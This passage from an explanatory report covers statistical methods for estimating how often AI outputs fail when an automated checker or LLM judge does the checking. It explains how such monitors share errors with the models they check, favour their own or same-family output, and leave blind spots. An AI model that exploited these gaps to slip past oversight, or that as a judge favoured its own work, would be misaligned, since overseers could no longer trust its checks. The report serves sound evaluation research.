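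If a company collects extra failures from the checker's own flags, the checker will appear to have 100% sensitivity. User reports would overrepresent the failures that users notice. Invented failures may be too easy to catch, as work at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and students, suggests. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) explain that the failures MagicSchool looks for are too rare in real traffic to measure directly. They created 570 severe failures for 21 checkers, and after some changes the checkers caught all of them. But the researchers had dropped borderline cases, so they don't treat this figure as the sensitivity to real failures. One checker had only 12 cases, so even with all of them caught, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity goes as low as 73.5%.

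MagicSchool also adjusted its checkers on the same ordinary test cases it used to report their flag rates, so the rates may be higher on new material. To estimate specificity fairly, a company should keep its calibration set separate from the examples it uses to improve the checker's instructions.

#### When human labels alone do better

Lee and colleagues compare their method with ignoring the checker and having people label the same number of random outputs. They assume the checker has labelled a practically unlimited number of outputs and that its sensitivity and specificity are equal. Under these assumptions, their method gives a more precise estimate only if failures are common enough.

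| Sensitivity and specificity | Failure rate above which the correction does better |
|---|---|
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 6.3% |
| 99% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% |

An accurate checker improves on human labels alone only when the failure rate is roughly above the false alarm rate. If sensitivity and specificity are both below about 85%, human labels alone do better at every failure rate. In the running example, human labels on 10,000 randomly chosen outputs would give an interval from about 0.4% to 0.7%, which is narrower than the corrected interval.

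#### Showing that the rate is below a limit

A company may only need to show that its failure rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into one for the flagged share, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the checker. For a limit of 1% and a checker with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the flagged share at the limit would be 1.89%. With the calibration set of 10,000 outputs above, the company could claim at 95% confidence that its failure rate was below the limit if the checker flagged less than about 1.72%. With a tenth as many labels, the threshold would fall to about 1.35%. The same system and checker, with 1.5% of outputs flagged, would therefore pass with the larger calibration set and fail with the smaller one. In the paper's experiments, every practical method did worse than an ideal test given the checker's exact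 error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two sets of outputs but doesn't estimate the checker's sensitivity or specificity. People label a small random sample, and the company subtracts the failure rate they find from the share the checker flags in that sample. It then subtracts this difference from the flagged share in the large set.

Suppose people find 60 failures in a random sample of 10,000 outputs and the checker flags 155 of the same outputs. The checker overcounts by 0.95 percentage points. If it flags 1.5% of the large set, the estimated failure rate is 1.5% − 0.95%, or 0.55%.

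A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the checker less influence when its labels are less informative:

estimated rate = failure share in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged share in the large set − flagged share in the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 ignores the checker. The best value in this example is about 0.34, so the estimate is 0.60% + 0.34 × (1.50% − 1.55%), or about 0.58%. The checker lowers the estimate slightly because the labelled sample has a slightly higher flag rate than usual.

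The following figures compare the methods for a true failure rate of 0.56%, a checker with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 10,000 human labels on randomly sampled outputs. They assume that the checker has also labelled a practically unlimited number of outputs.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points | Number of labels needed for the same precision without a checker |
|---|---|---|
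| Human labels alone | 0.15 | 10,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.22 | 4,300 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.20 | 5,400 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.12 | 14,300 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this order holds generally for the three methods that use a checker. In large samples, plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the checker is perfect, and the tuned version is at least as precise as any comparable method. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people chose between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. With human labels for a random 10% of the votes (fewer than 50 per comparison), the tuned version gave 90% confidence intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the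 Rogan-Gladen correction.

Those judges were much less accurate than the checker in the running example, and people preferred Claude about half the time. Chen and colleagues never simulated a true rate below 10%. Their proof covers lower rates, but the exact differences in width don't apply to rare failures.

#### Using bounds on the checker's errors

With few labels, an estimated sensitivity or specificity can be far from the truth by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by restricting both rates to plausible ranges. The method calculates these ranges from the human-labelled outputs as 75% credible intervals, which widen when there are fewer labels. It then looks for the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and specificity within those ranges that best explains all the labels.

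On collections of toxic comments and unsafe answers, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference. Collecting roughly a tenth more human labels would give the same improvement. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

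A range that excludes the true value can bias the estimate, and running the checker on more outputs won't remove it. For rare failures, the range for specificity matters most. At a failure rate of 0.56%, an error in the assumed specificity shifts the estimate about 177 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. Shen and colleagues' formal analysis covers fixed values instead of ranges, so the evidence for the full method comes mainly from their experiments.

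### How many human labels a checker can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that no unbiased method based on random labels can increase their value by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the checker's labels and the human ones. Even an unlimited number of checked outputs can't get past this limit. The next table applies it to a checker with 90% sensitivity.

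| Failure rate | Limit with 99% specificity | Limit with 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56% | 1.43 | 8.5 |
| 0.01% | 1.01 | 1.7 |

When the failure rate is 0.01% and the checker's specificity is 99%, using the checker reduces the number of human labels needed by less than 1%, even though it agrees with people on about 99% of outputs.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor can't exceed two if the checker makes mistakes at least as often as the system it checks. If the checker makes half as many mistakes, the limit rises to four, and a tenfold saving requires a checker that makes at most a fifth as many. In their tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the best possible factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the factor stayed below two for models about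 as good as the judge or better.

Larger savings are possible when checking is much easier than the original task. For example, a program can tell whether a quotation appears in an article far more reliably than a model can summarise the article.

#### Choosing which outputs people label

The limit also assumes that people label randomly chosen outputs. A company can further reduce the number of labels it needs by using the checker to choose which outputs people read, as in the stratified sampling described earlier. Suppose reviewers label 2,000 outputs that the checker flagged and 8,000 that it passed, without knowing which are which. In the running example, the margin of error falls to about 0.06 percentage points, which would otherwise take labels on about 59,000 randomly chosen outputs.

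This works because about a third of the flagged outputs are real failures, so reviewers can quickly measure how many failures the checker catches. The estimate of missed failures is rougher, because reviewers would find only four or five among the 8,000 passed outputs. If the overall failure rate were 0.01%, they would probably find none. By the rule of three, they could then rule out only missed-failure rates above about 0.04%, which is four times the overall rate.

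A company that can alter its model can also amplify the failing behaviour and estimate the original model's failure rate from the amplified outputs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this with a single labelled batch of 1,024 outputs. Its estimates matched direct counts down to rates of a few failures in 100,000, but they were less reliable on programming tasks where failures could take several forms. When the amplified outputs included few of the original model's failures, the estimate could be far too low, or far too high if a single rare failure dominated it.

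### When the calibration no longer fits

Human labels remain useful only while the checker makes the same kinds of errors as on the calibration set. Suppose an update raises the true failure rate from 0.56% to 5%, but the checker still has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, so it flags 5.45% of outputs. If the company uses its old human labels, the methods give different estimates.

| Method, using the old labels | Estimated failure rate |
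|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 5.0% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 4.5% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.9% |

The tuned version was the most precise before the update but is now the furthest from the truth, because it relies most on the old failure rate. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias in simulations where the calibration set and the live outputs had different failure rates. Of the methods they compared, only the Rogan-Gladen correction remained unbiased. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when there is a fresh random sample of labels, while the Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse old labels if the checker's error rates have not changed.

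#### Changes in users and topics

Those error rates can change even if nobody alters the checker. Suppose its specificity is 99.5% for conversations about software and 97% for those about health. If 80% of conversations are about software and 20% are about health, its overall specificity is 99%. If the health share rises to 30%, overall specificity falls to 98.75%. A company that still assumes 99% would see its estimated failure rate rise from 0.56% to 0.84%, although the system fails no more often.

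The company can avoid this mistake by correcting the estimated failure rate for each topic separately and weighting the results by current traffic. Lee and colleagues suggest the same approach for other features that affect a judge, such as the length of an answer. But each group then needs enough labels of its own, and a new topic has none.

#### Changes in the model being checked

A new model may make mistakes that are harder for the checker to detect. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

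| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same judge error rates to correct both models' results made the comparison worse than leaving them uncorrected. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on Qwen's answers but only 1.09 on Gemma's, barely better than the 1.00 expected from guessing. Even tuned prediction-powered inference, which correctly put Gemma ahead, greatly overstated its lead.

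Fiedler recommends comparing these sums before sharing a calibration set between models. A clear difference is a reason not to share it, but sharing can be unsafe even without one. On mathematics questions, the judge's sums did not clearly differ between the models, which were almost equally accurate. Shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

#### Changes in the checker

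At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to the model behind one checker cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day. Rohlfs and colleagues found that only the measurement had changed. A company that used the old checker's error rates to correct the new checker's flag count would have concluded that most of its answers were false.

This kind of change takes less work to handle than others if the company has kept its labelled outputs, because it can run the new checker on them and calculate new error rates without new human labels.

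| What has changed | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| The checker's model, instructions or threshold | Run the new checker on the existing labelled outputs |
| The system's model or instructions | Label a new random sample of its outputs |
| The mix of users, languages or topics | Reweight groups that already have enough labels, and label outputs from new ones |
| The written rule | Relabel the old outputs under the new rule, then run the checker on them with the new rule |

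Some changes go unnoticed, so the company also needs to label a new sample regularly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 99% to 98.5%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs about 2,800 sound outputs. With a monthly sample of 200, it would usually miss the fall, even though such a fall could raise the estimated failure rate from zero to 0.56%.

### What a published rate should state

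Fiedler argues that reports should name the correction method, describe the calibration set, and give the checker's error rates with confidence intervals. For a service whose outputs each have one viewer, readers also need to know which outputs the rate covers. A useful statement might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Our checker flagged 1.5% of one million random English text answers from 1 to 7 November. After a Rogan-Gladen correction, we estimate that 0.56% broke our rule on invented quotations (95% interval 0.33% to 0.79%, including uncertainty about the checker). On answers from the same model and week that people had labelled, the checker passed 99% of 9,900 sound answers and caught 90% of 100 failures.

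The company should also publish the rule, the checker's version, how it found the 100 failures and how often its reviewers disagreed. When it compares two models, it should state whether each had its own calibration set. If the checker is little better than guessing, or clearly more accurate on one model's answers than the other's, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

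## When the checker makes the same mistakes as the model it checks

A checker that catches 90% of failures overall may still miss nearly every failure of one kind. This is most likely when the checker is a language model that has learned the same false information as the model it checks. Suppose a chatbot recommends an outdated drug dose because the textbooks in its training data were old, and the checker was trained on the same textbooks. The checker passes the answer because it matches what the checker learned.

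### How two models come to share errors

Most language models learn from large collections of web pages and books that overlap heavily, so a mistake repeated on many websites can end up in all the models. Companies also use similar training methods. If several companies reward answers that sound confident, their chatbots may all learn to give overconfident answers, and their checkers may all learn to accept them.

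*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways two models can be closely related. They can belong to one family, with a common design and much of the same training data. One can be a further-trained version of the other. Or a developer can train one on text that the other generated, which may pass on the other's mistakes as well as its style.

Buyers often can't find out whether two models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer. The two models gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Disclosure can reveal unexpected links. Perplexity's Decider, a model for grading and classification, is a further-trained version of Qwen, but its training code uses a model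 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series to label some examples. A company that used the Decider to check a GPT-5.6 chatbot might wrongly assume that the two were unrelated.

Judges can also make the same mistakes because they all read the same incomplete criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had judges grade essays by learners of English. Human raters put 36.3% of their scores in the top two of five levels, while none of five judge set-ups put more than 4.2% there. The researchers suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but the researchers couldn't rule out other causes. If they are right, rewriting the criteria would help more than adding another judge.

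### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of failures, and a company blocks any output that either one flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation of r, both miss

0.01 + 0.09r

which is 3.25% when r is 0.25. These figures are illustrative, since real miss rates and correlations vary with the task.

| Correlation between misses | Failures that both checkers miss | Out of 10,000 failures |
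|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 325 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 550 |
| 1 | 10% | 1,000 |

For checkers with different miss rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share of errors that independent checkers would both miss, and the second is the share that the correlation adds. A company can therefore reduce shared misses by making its checkers more accurate or by making their misses less correlated. With two checkers that each miss 10% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering both miss rates from 10% to 8% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 has about the same effect.

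To measure r, the company can run both checkers on failures that people have labelled. Suppose each checker misses 100 out of 1,000 failures, and 40 of these are the same, so 4% of the failures get past both checkers. The correlation r is then (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33.

The formula also applies to a chatbot and its judge. Suppose each would answer 10% of questions wrongly, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Both would be wrong on 3.25% of questions, which is 32.5% of the questions the chatbot gets wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would be 10%. The judge might still catch some of these shared failures, for example when its own wrong answer differs from the chatbot's.

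### Judges that favour text like their own

A judge that makes the same error as the model it checks can't detect that error. Self-preference is a different problem, in which a judge rates its own text, or text like it, above equally good text from elsewhere. Such a judge might be too lenient even when it has all the facts it needs to detect an error.

Some early measurements confused guessing with self-preference. When a judge doesn't know the answer to a hard question, it may choose a wrong answer more or less at random, which looks like self-preference if that answer happens to be its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated experiments from four earlier papers with a control. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, then measured how much less often the judge chose it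 than its own.

On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and 44% of the experiments showed no remaining bias or a bias in the opposite direction. Some judges still favoured themselves. On one set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B had a 43.5% chance of choosing its own answer when it was the worse one, 22.9 percentage points higher than its chance of choosing another model's worse answer. But for these requests, a majority vote of three other models decided which answer was worse, so a mistake those models shared could distort the result.

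In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The same models then rated the selections without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but this preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and left out two judges whose scores hardly varied.

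Chae and colleagues then told the judges, sometimes falsely, either that a selection was "your own selection" or that it was the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, regardless of their true source. A company should therefore avoid telling a judge which model wrote an answer.

When models compare written answers as judges, they do favor answers from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), which compared one another's answers to 194 prompts. No model judged its own answers. Over 9,312 judgments, answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges.

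The size of the bias also depends on how it is calculated. If the researchers had only measured how much more a judge supported its own family than other families, Qwen would have seemed biased by 16 points and Yi by none. Most of that difference arose because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each showed a bias of 7.6 points.

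Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. On average, judges gave each word or word fragment in a same-family answer about twice the probability they gave those in other answers, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This explanation would fit the results of Chae and colleagues, whose judges saw no model-written text, but neither study proves the cause. The judges in the study by Awuni and colleagues were also older models, and they chose a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

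A judge's preference for its own output can also extend to models trained on that output. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained small models on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then compared the small models, and each favoured the one trained on its own answers. The average bias was about as large as if each judge had given that model 62% to 64% of the wins and the other judge had given it only 36% to 38%. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the bias was close to zero. The bias grew with the share of training text that came from the judge.

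### How often models fail together

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges overrate models that make mistakes similar to their own. They used multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 8,707 difficult questions. With the multiple-choice versions, they measured each model's accuracy and how much its answers overlapped with each judge's. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to the open-ended versions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers.

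The measure of similarity resembles Cohen's kappa. It is 0 if two models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 if they always agree. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice test (51% against 41%).

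Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. So as a chatbot improves and its remaining errors become harder for people to spot, they may also become harder for other companies' models to spot. The study shows a correlation in multiple-choice tests. The researchers couldn't make a model less similar without also changing its abilities, so they couldn't test whether similarity itself causes the higher scores.

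Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar result in a larger study, using a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

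Models with nothing in common could still agree more often than random choice would predict, because they might pick the same tempting wrong option. But tempting options alone don't explain why models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often than others. More accurate pairs also agreed more often, even when the two models came from different companies and had different designs.

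The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest, which imitates a judge that relies on its own knowledge. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong whenever the judge was wrong. A company that checks a new chatbot with an older judge could therefore see more false alarms as the chatbot improves.

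Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models with public weights, from five families, on five collections of true and false claims. They measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. The models judged claims that neither had written, so the study didn't directly measure how often a judge accepts another model's mistakes. The researchers think errors might be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

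They obtained each model's verdict in two ways. They measured the probability the model gave to answering "yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on labelled claims to predict whether a claim was true from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

### Choosing a checker from another family

Companies often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a checker from a different family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with two types of probe that draw the boundary between true and false claims in different ways.

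| | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. With the logistic probe, that share rose slightly because two families contained only one model each, and these less accurate models appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, the share was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

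A checker with a different design may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary judges with two decision models, the Decider and TypeSafe's Jev, which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They looked at how three ordinary judges had graded the items on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

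Some of these "mistakes" may have been matters of opinion. Among the items that several people had rated, Jev made 72 confident errors, and the raters disagreed on 62 of them. But the result is still a problem for a system in which a cheap checker decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a second checker, because the confident mistakes never reach the second checker. When one of the three ordinary judges served as the second checker, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. It often cut costs by more than half, which may be a better reason to use it.

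### Panels of judges

If judges made independent errors, a majority vote would quickly become very accurate as more judges were added. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct.

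The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/r, or about 2.6. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel did much worse, and on most tasks it also did worse than its best member.

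| Task | Panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentences, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Comparing sentences, another set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Choosing one judge from each model family didn't help, and the three most correlated pairs of judges each combined two different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, but even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

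Panels can still be useful. A company can identify its best judge only by comparing all the judges with human labels, and a panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. A panel can also outperform its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, reports that a panel of 21 judge set-ups did so, even though it carried only as much information as about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

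Panels of judges can also reduce false alarms. At MagicSchool, Rohlfs and colleagues found that panels helped on the most critical cases. To save money, the software stopped at the first judge that passed an output, so good outputs usually needed only one judge. This suits a service whose main problem is false alarms, but a single lenient judge can let a failure through.

### Requiring every judge to approve

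A company that worries more about misses can instead accept an output only if every judge passes it. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this rule on database queries, short programs that retrieve information such as last month's sales. Six models each wrote a query for 82 requests. The same models then judged all 492 queries, in every possible committee of one to six members.

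To decide which queries were correct, the researchers ran each one on ten test databases, rather than relying on a model, and compared the results with those of a query that a person had written. They counted a query as correct only if its results matched on all ten.

Single judges varied widely, and some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best committees of two or three accepted somewhat fewer wrong queries and still accepted nearly all the correct ones. Committees of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. If five judges each independently rejected 5% of correct queries, together they would reject about 23%.

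The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. One of the six models, CodeLlama 34B, was no better than chance at telling its correct queries from its wrong ones, while the strongest models judged their own work well. The study used only 82 requests about one online shop, so it can't show which committee would work best elsewhere.

Unanimous approval can still be a shared mistake. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

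Disagreement between judges is still a useful reason to involve a person. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, proposes this for checking whether AI systems comply with regulations. But disagreement only reveals errors that the judges don't share. When Gorbett and colleagues compared the verdicts of two models' probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

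### Reading a model's activations

A model's activations may contain information that its answer doesn't, so a probe might catch errors that a judge's written verdict misses. Gorbett and colleagues compared mass-mean probes with ordinary yes-or-no verdicts, after adjusting the verdicts so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. The table divides the false claims that both models accepted into the two terms of the formula.

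| | Yes-or-no verdicts | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all the improvement came from better accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the verdicts, at 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the verdicts. The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled claims, which the models didn't get for their verdicts. A probe also requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a judge from another provider usually don't have.

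Activations can also help people find shared errors. The researchers trained a detector on claims that two models' probes had both accepted, each labeled true or false. Of the tenth of claims it ranked most likely to be false, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the collection, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. The detector was much less reliable on collections it hadn't seen in training, so a company would need new labels whenever its users moved to new topics.

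### When checking is easier than producing

These results all concern checkers that rely largely on what they have learned. When checking is easier than producing, a checker can be right about an answer it couldn't have written, just as many people can check a completed sudoku they couldn't have solved. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI oversight has shown promise on such tasks.

A checker becomes more independent when it can consult something outside both models. A judge may have learned the same false quotation as the chatbot, but a program that searches the article for the exact words doesn't depend on what either model learned. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, however convincing the proof sounds. Kumar and colleagues found that even a language model judge does much better when it has the source document.

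These checks also work for outputs that only one user sees, as long as something outside the model can test what the output claims or does.

| Output for one user | Independent check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| News summary | A program looks up each quotation in the article | Whether the summary is fair |
| Database command | Software runs it on a copy of the data | Whether the result is what the user wanted |
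| Recipe | A program compares the ingredients with the user's allergies | Allergies the user hasn't mentioned |
| Travel plan | A program looks up each train in the timetable | Whether the plan suits the traveller |
| Game level | A program plays it through to the exit | Whether it is enjoyable |
| Mathematical proof | A proof checker tests each step | Whether the formal statement matches the user's question |
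| Relationship advice | None for most of it | Whether the advice is good for this person |

The database command that would have deleted every account looked convincing to a user who couldn't read it. Software could run the command on a copy of the database first and report that it had removed all 5,000 accounts, so the user would see the problem without understanding the code. But running a command doesn't always show whether it is right. Ullah and Serwadda had a correct query to check against for every request, which a real user asking for a query doesn't have.

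Checks that use outside sources or tools can also share the model's errors. If a chatbot and its judge use the same outdated medical guideline, the judge will accept the chatbot's outdated dose. If one model writes both a program and its tests, both can reflect the same misreading of the request. The answer must also be put into a form that a tool can test, and a language model that does this can introduce its own errors.

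The judge has no outside reference, such as a timetable or a test, for checking relationship advice, emotional support and much of what a companion chatbot writes. It has to rely on its own standard for a good reply, which it may share with the chatbot.

### Why a second AI auditor postpones the question

A company that doesn't trust its judge could have a second model audit the judge's verdicts. Suppose the two agree on 950 of 1,000 answers. They may have been right about all 950, or made the same mistake on 100 of them. The verdicts would look the same either way, so the company still has to decide whether to trust the auditor, and it would face the same question about a third model.

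Gorbett and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept the first and reject the second, their verdicts are consistent, so only someone who knows which number is larger can tell that both models are wrong.

Logic alone can expose some shared errors. If two models both accept two claims that contradict each other, they share at least one error, even if nobody knows which claim is false. The researchers used such contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error without labels showing which claims were true. On the worst of the four collections where they calculated this risk, 37% of what two models agreed on was false, but contradictions could prove an error rate of only 11%. A model that never contradicted itself would appear to have no errors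 on this test, however many it made.

Statistical corrections that measure judges' shared errors against a reference set need that set to be trustworthy too. If the people or models that built it have the same biases as the judges, the correction will be wrong without any sign of a problem. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate this contamination, but every real panel of judges it tested failed a preliminary check of the method's assumptions.

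Deciding whether to trust a checker requires evidence from outside the models, such as human labels, test results or a reliable source. Human labelers share mistakes too. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth only four to six independent votes, though that was still about twice as many as the nine AI judges provided. Labelers should also avoid help from a model related to the judge, or they may copy the errors they are supposed to find.

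To look for shared misses, people should label a random sample of the outputs that every checker passed. If they find no failures in 3,000 of these, the rule of three puts the failure rate among passed outputs below 0.1%, provided they recognise the failures they read. This bound doesn't depend on how similar the checkers are.

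## Checking outputs that are private or closed to outsiders

Someone has to read a random sample of outputs to label it. Many users would prefer that no one read theirs, and some companies have built systems that prevent their own staff from seeing outputs. The checks that remain possible depend on where the model runs and who keeps a copy of its outputs.

### Who can see what

| Arrangement | Who can read an output | What the provider can do | What outsiders can do |
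|---|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps logs | The user and authorised staff | Sample outputs, review them, run any checker and recheck old outputs | Open test accounts and ask users to donate conversations |
| The provider promises not to read or keep outputs | The user | Run a checker before deleting the output, count its flags and collect reports | The same, if users have their own copies |
| The model runs on the user's device | The user | Put a checker on the device, collect reports and test its own devices | Test the model on a device they own |

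Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a group of servers for tasks that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's privacy page of September 2026, the servers retain nothing after they return a result, and Apple can't see the content. Apple may record the approximate size of a request and its response, the feature involved and the time taken. Apple might be able to use these records to detect that a feature had started returning empty answers, but couldn't use them to detect false ones.

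A checker could run on such a server before the answer leaves it. But once the server has deleted the answer, nobody can relabel it under a new rule or find out whether the checker missed a failure. The company would have to calibrate its checker on invented conversations or volunteers' conversations, either of which may differ from other users' conversations.

A checker on a phone can compare a summary of a message with the full message, and judges do much better with the source than without it. When the checker finds a conflict, the phone can show the original message instead. However, the checker has to fit within the phone's memory and battery life, and if the same model both writes and checks the summary, it may repeat its mistake when checking.

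Phones can also help estimate a failure rate without revealing their own results. In randomised response, a technique from survey research, a phone tosses a virtual coin for each summary. On heads, it reports the checker's real verdict. On tails, it tosses again and reports "fail" or "pass" at random. If the checker flags a share f of all summaries, the share of "fail" reports will be

0.25 + 0.5f

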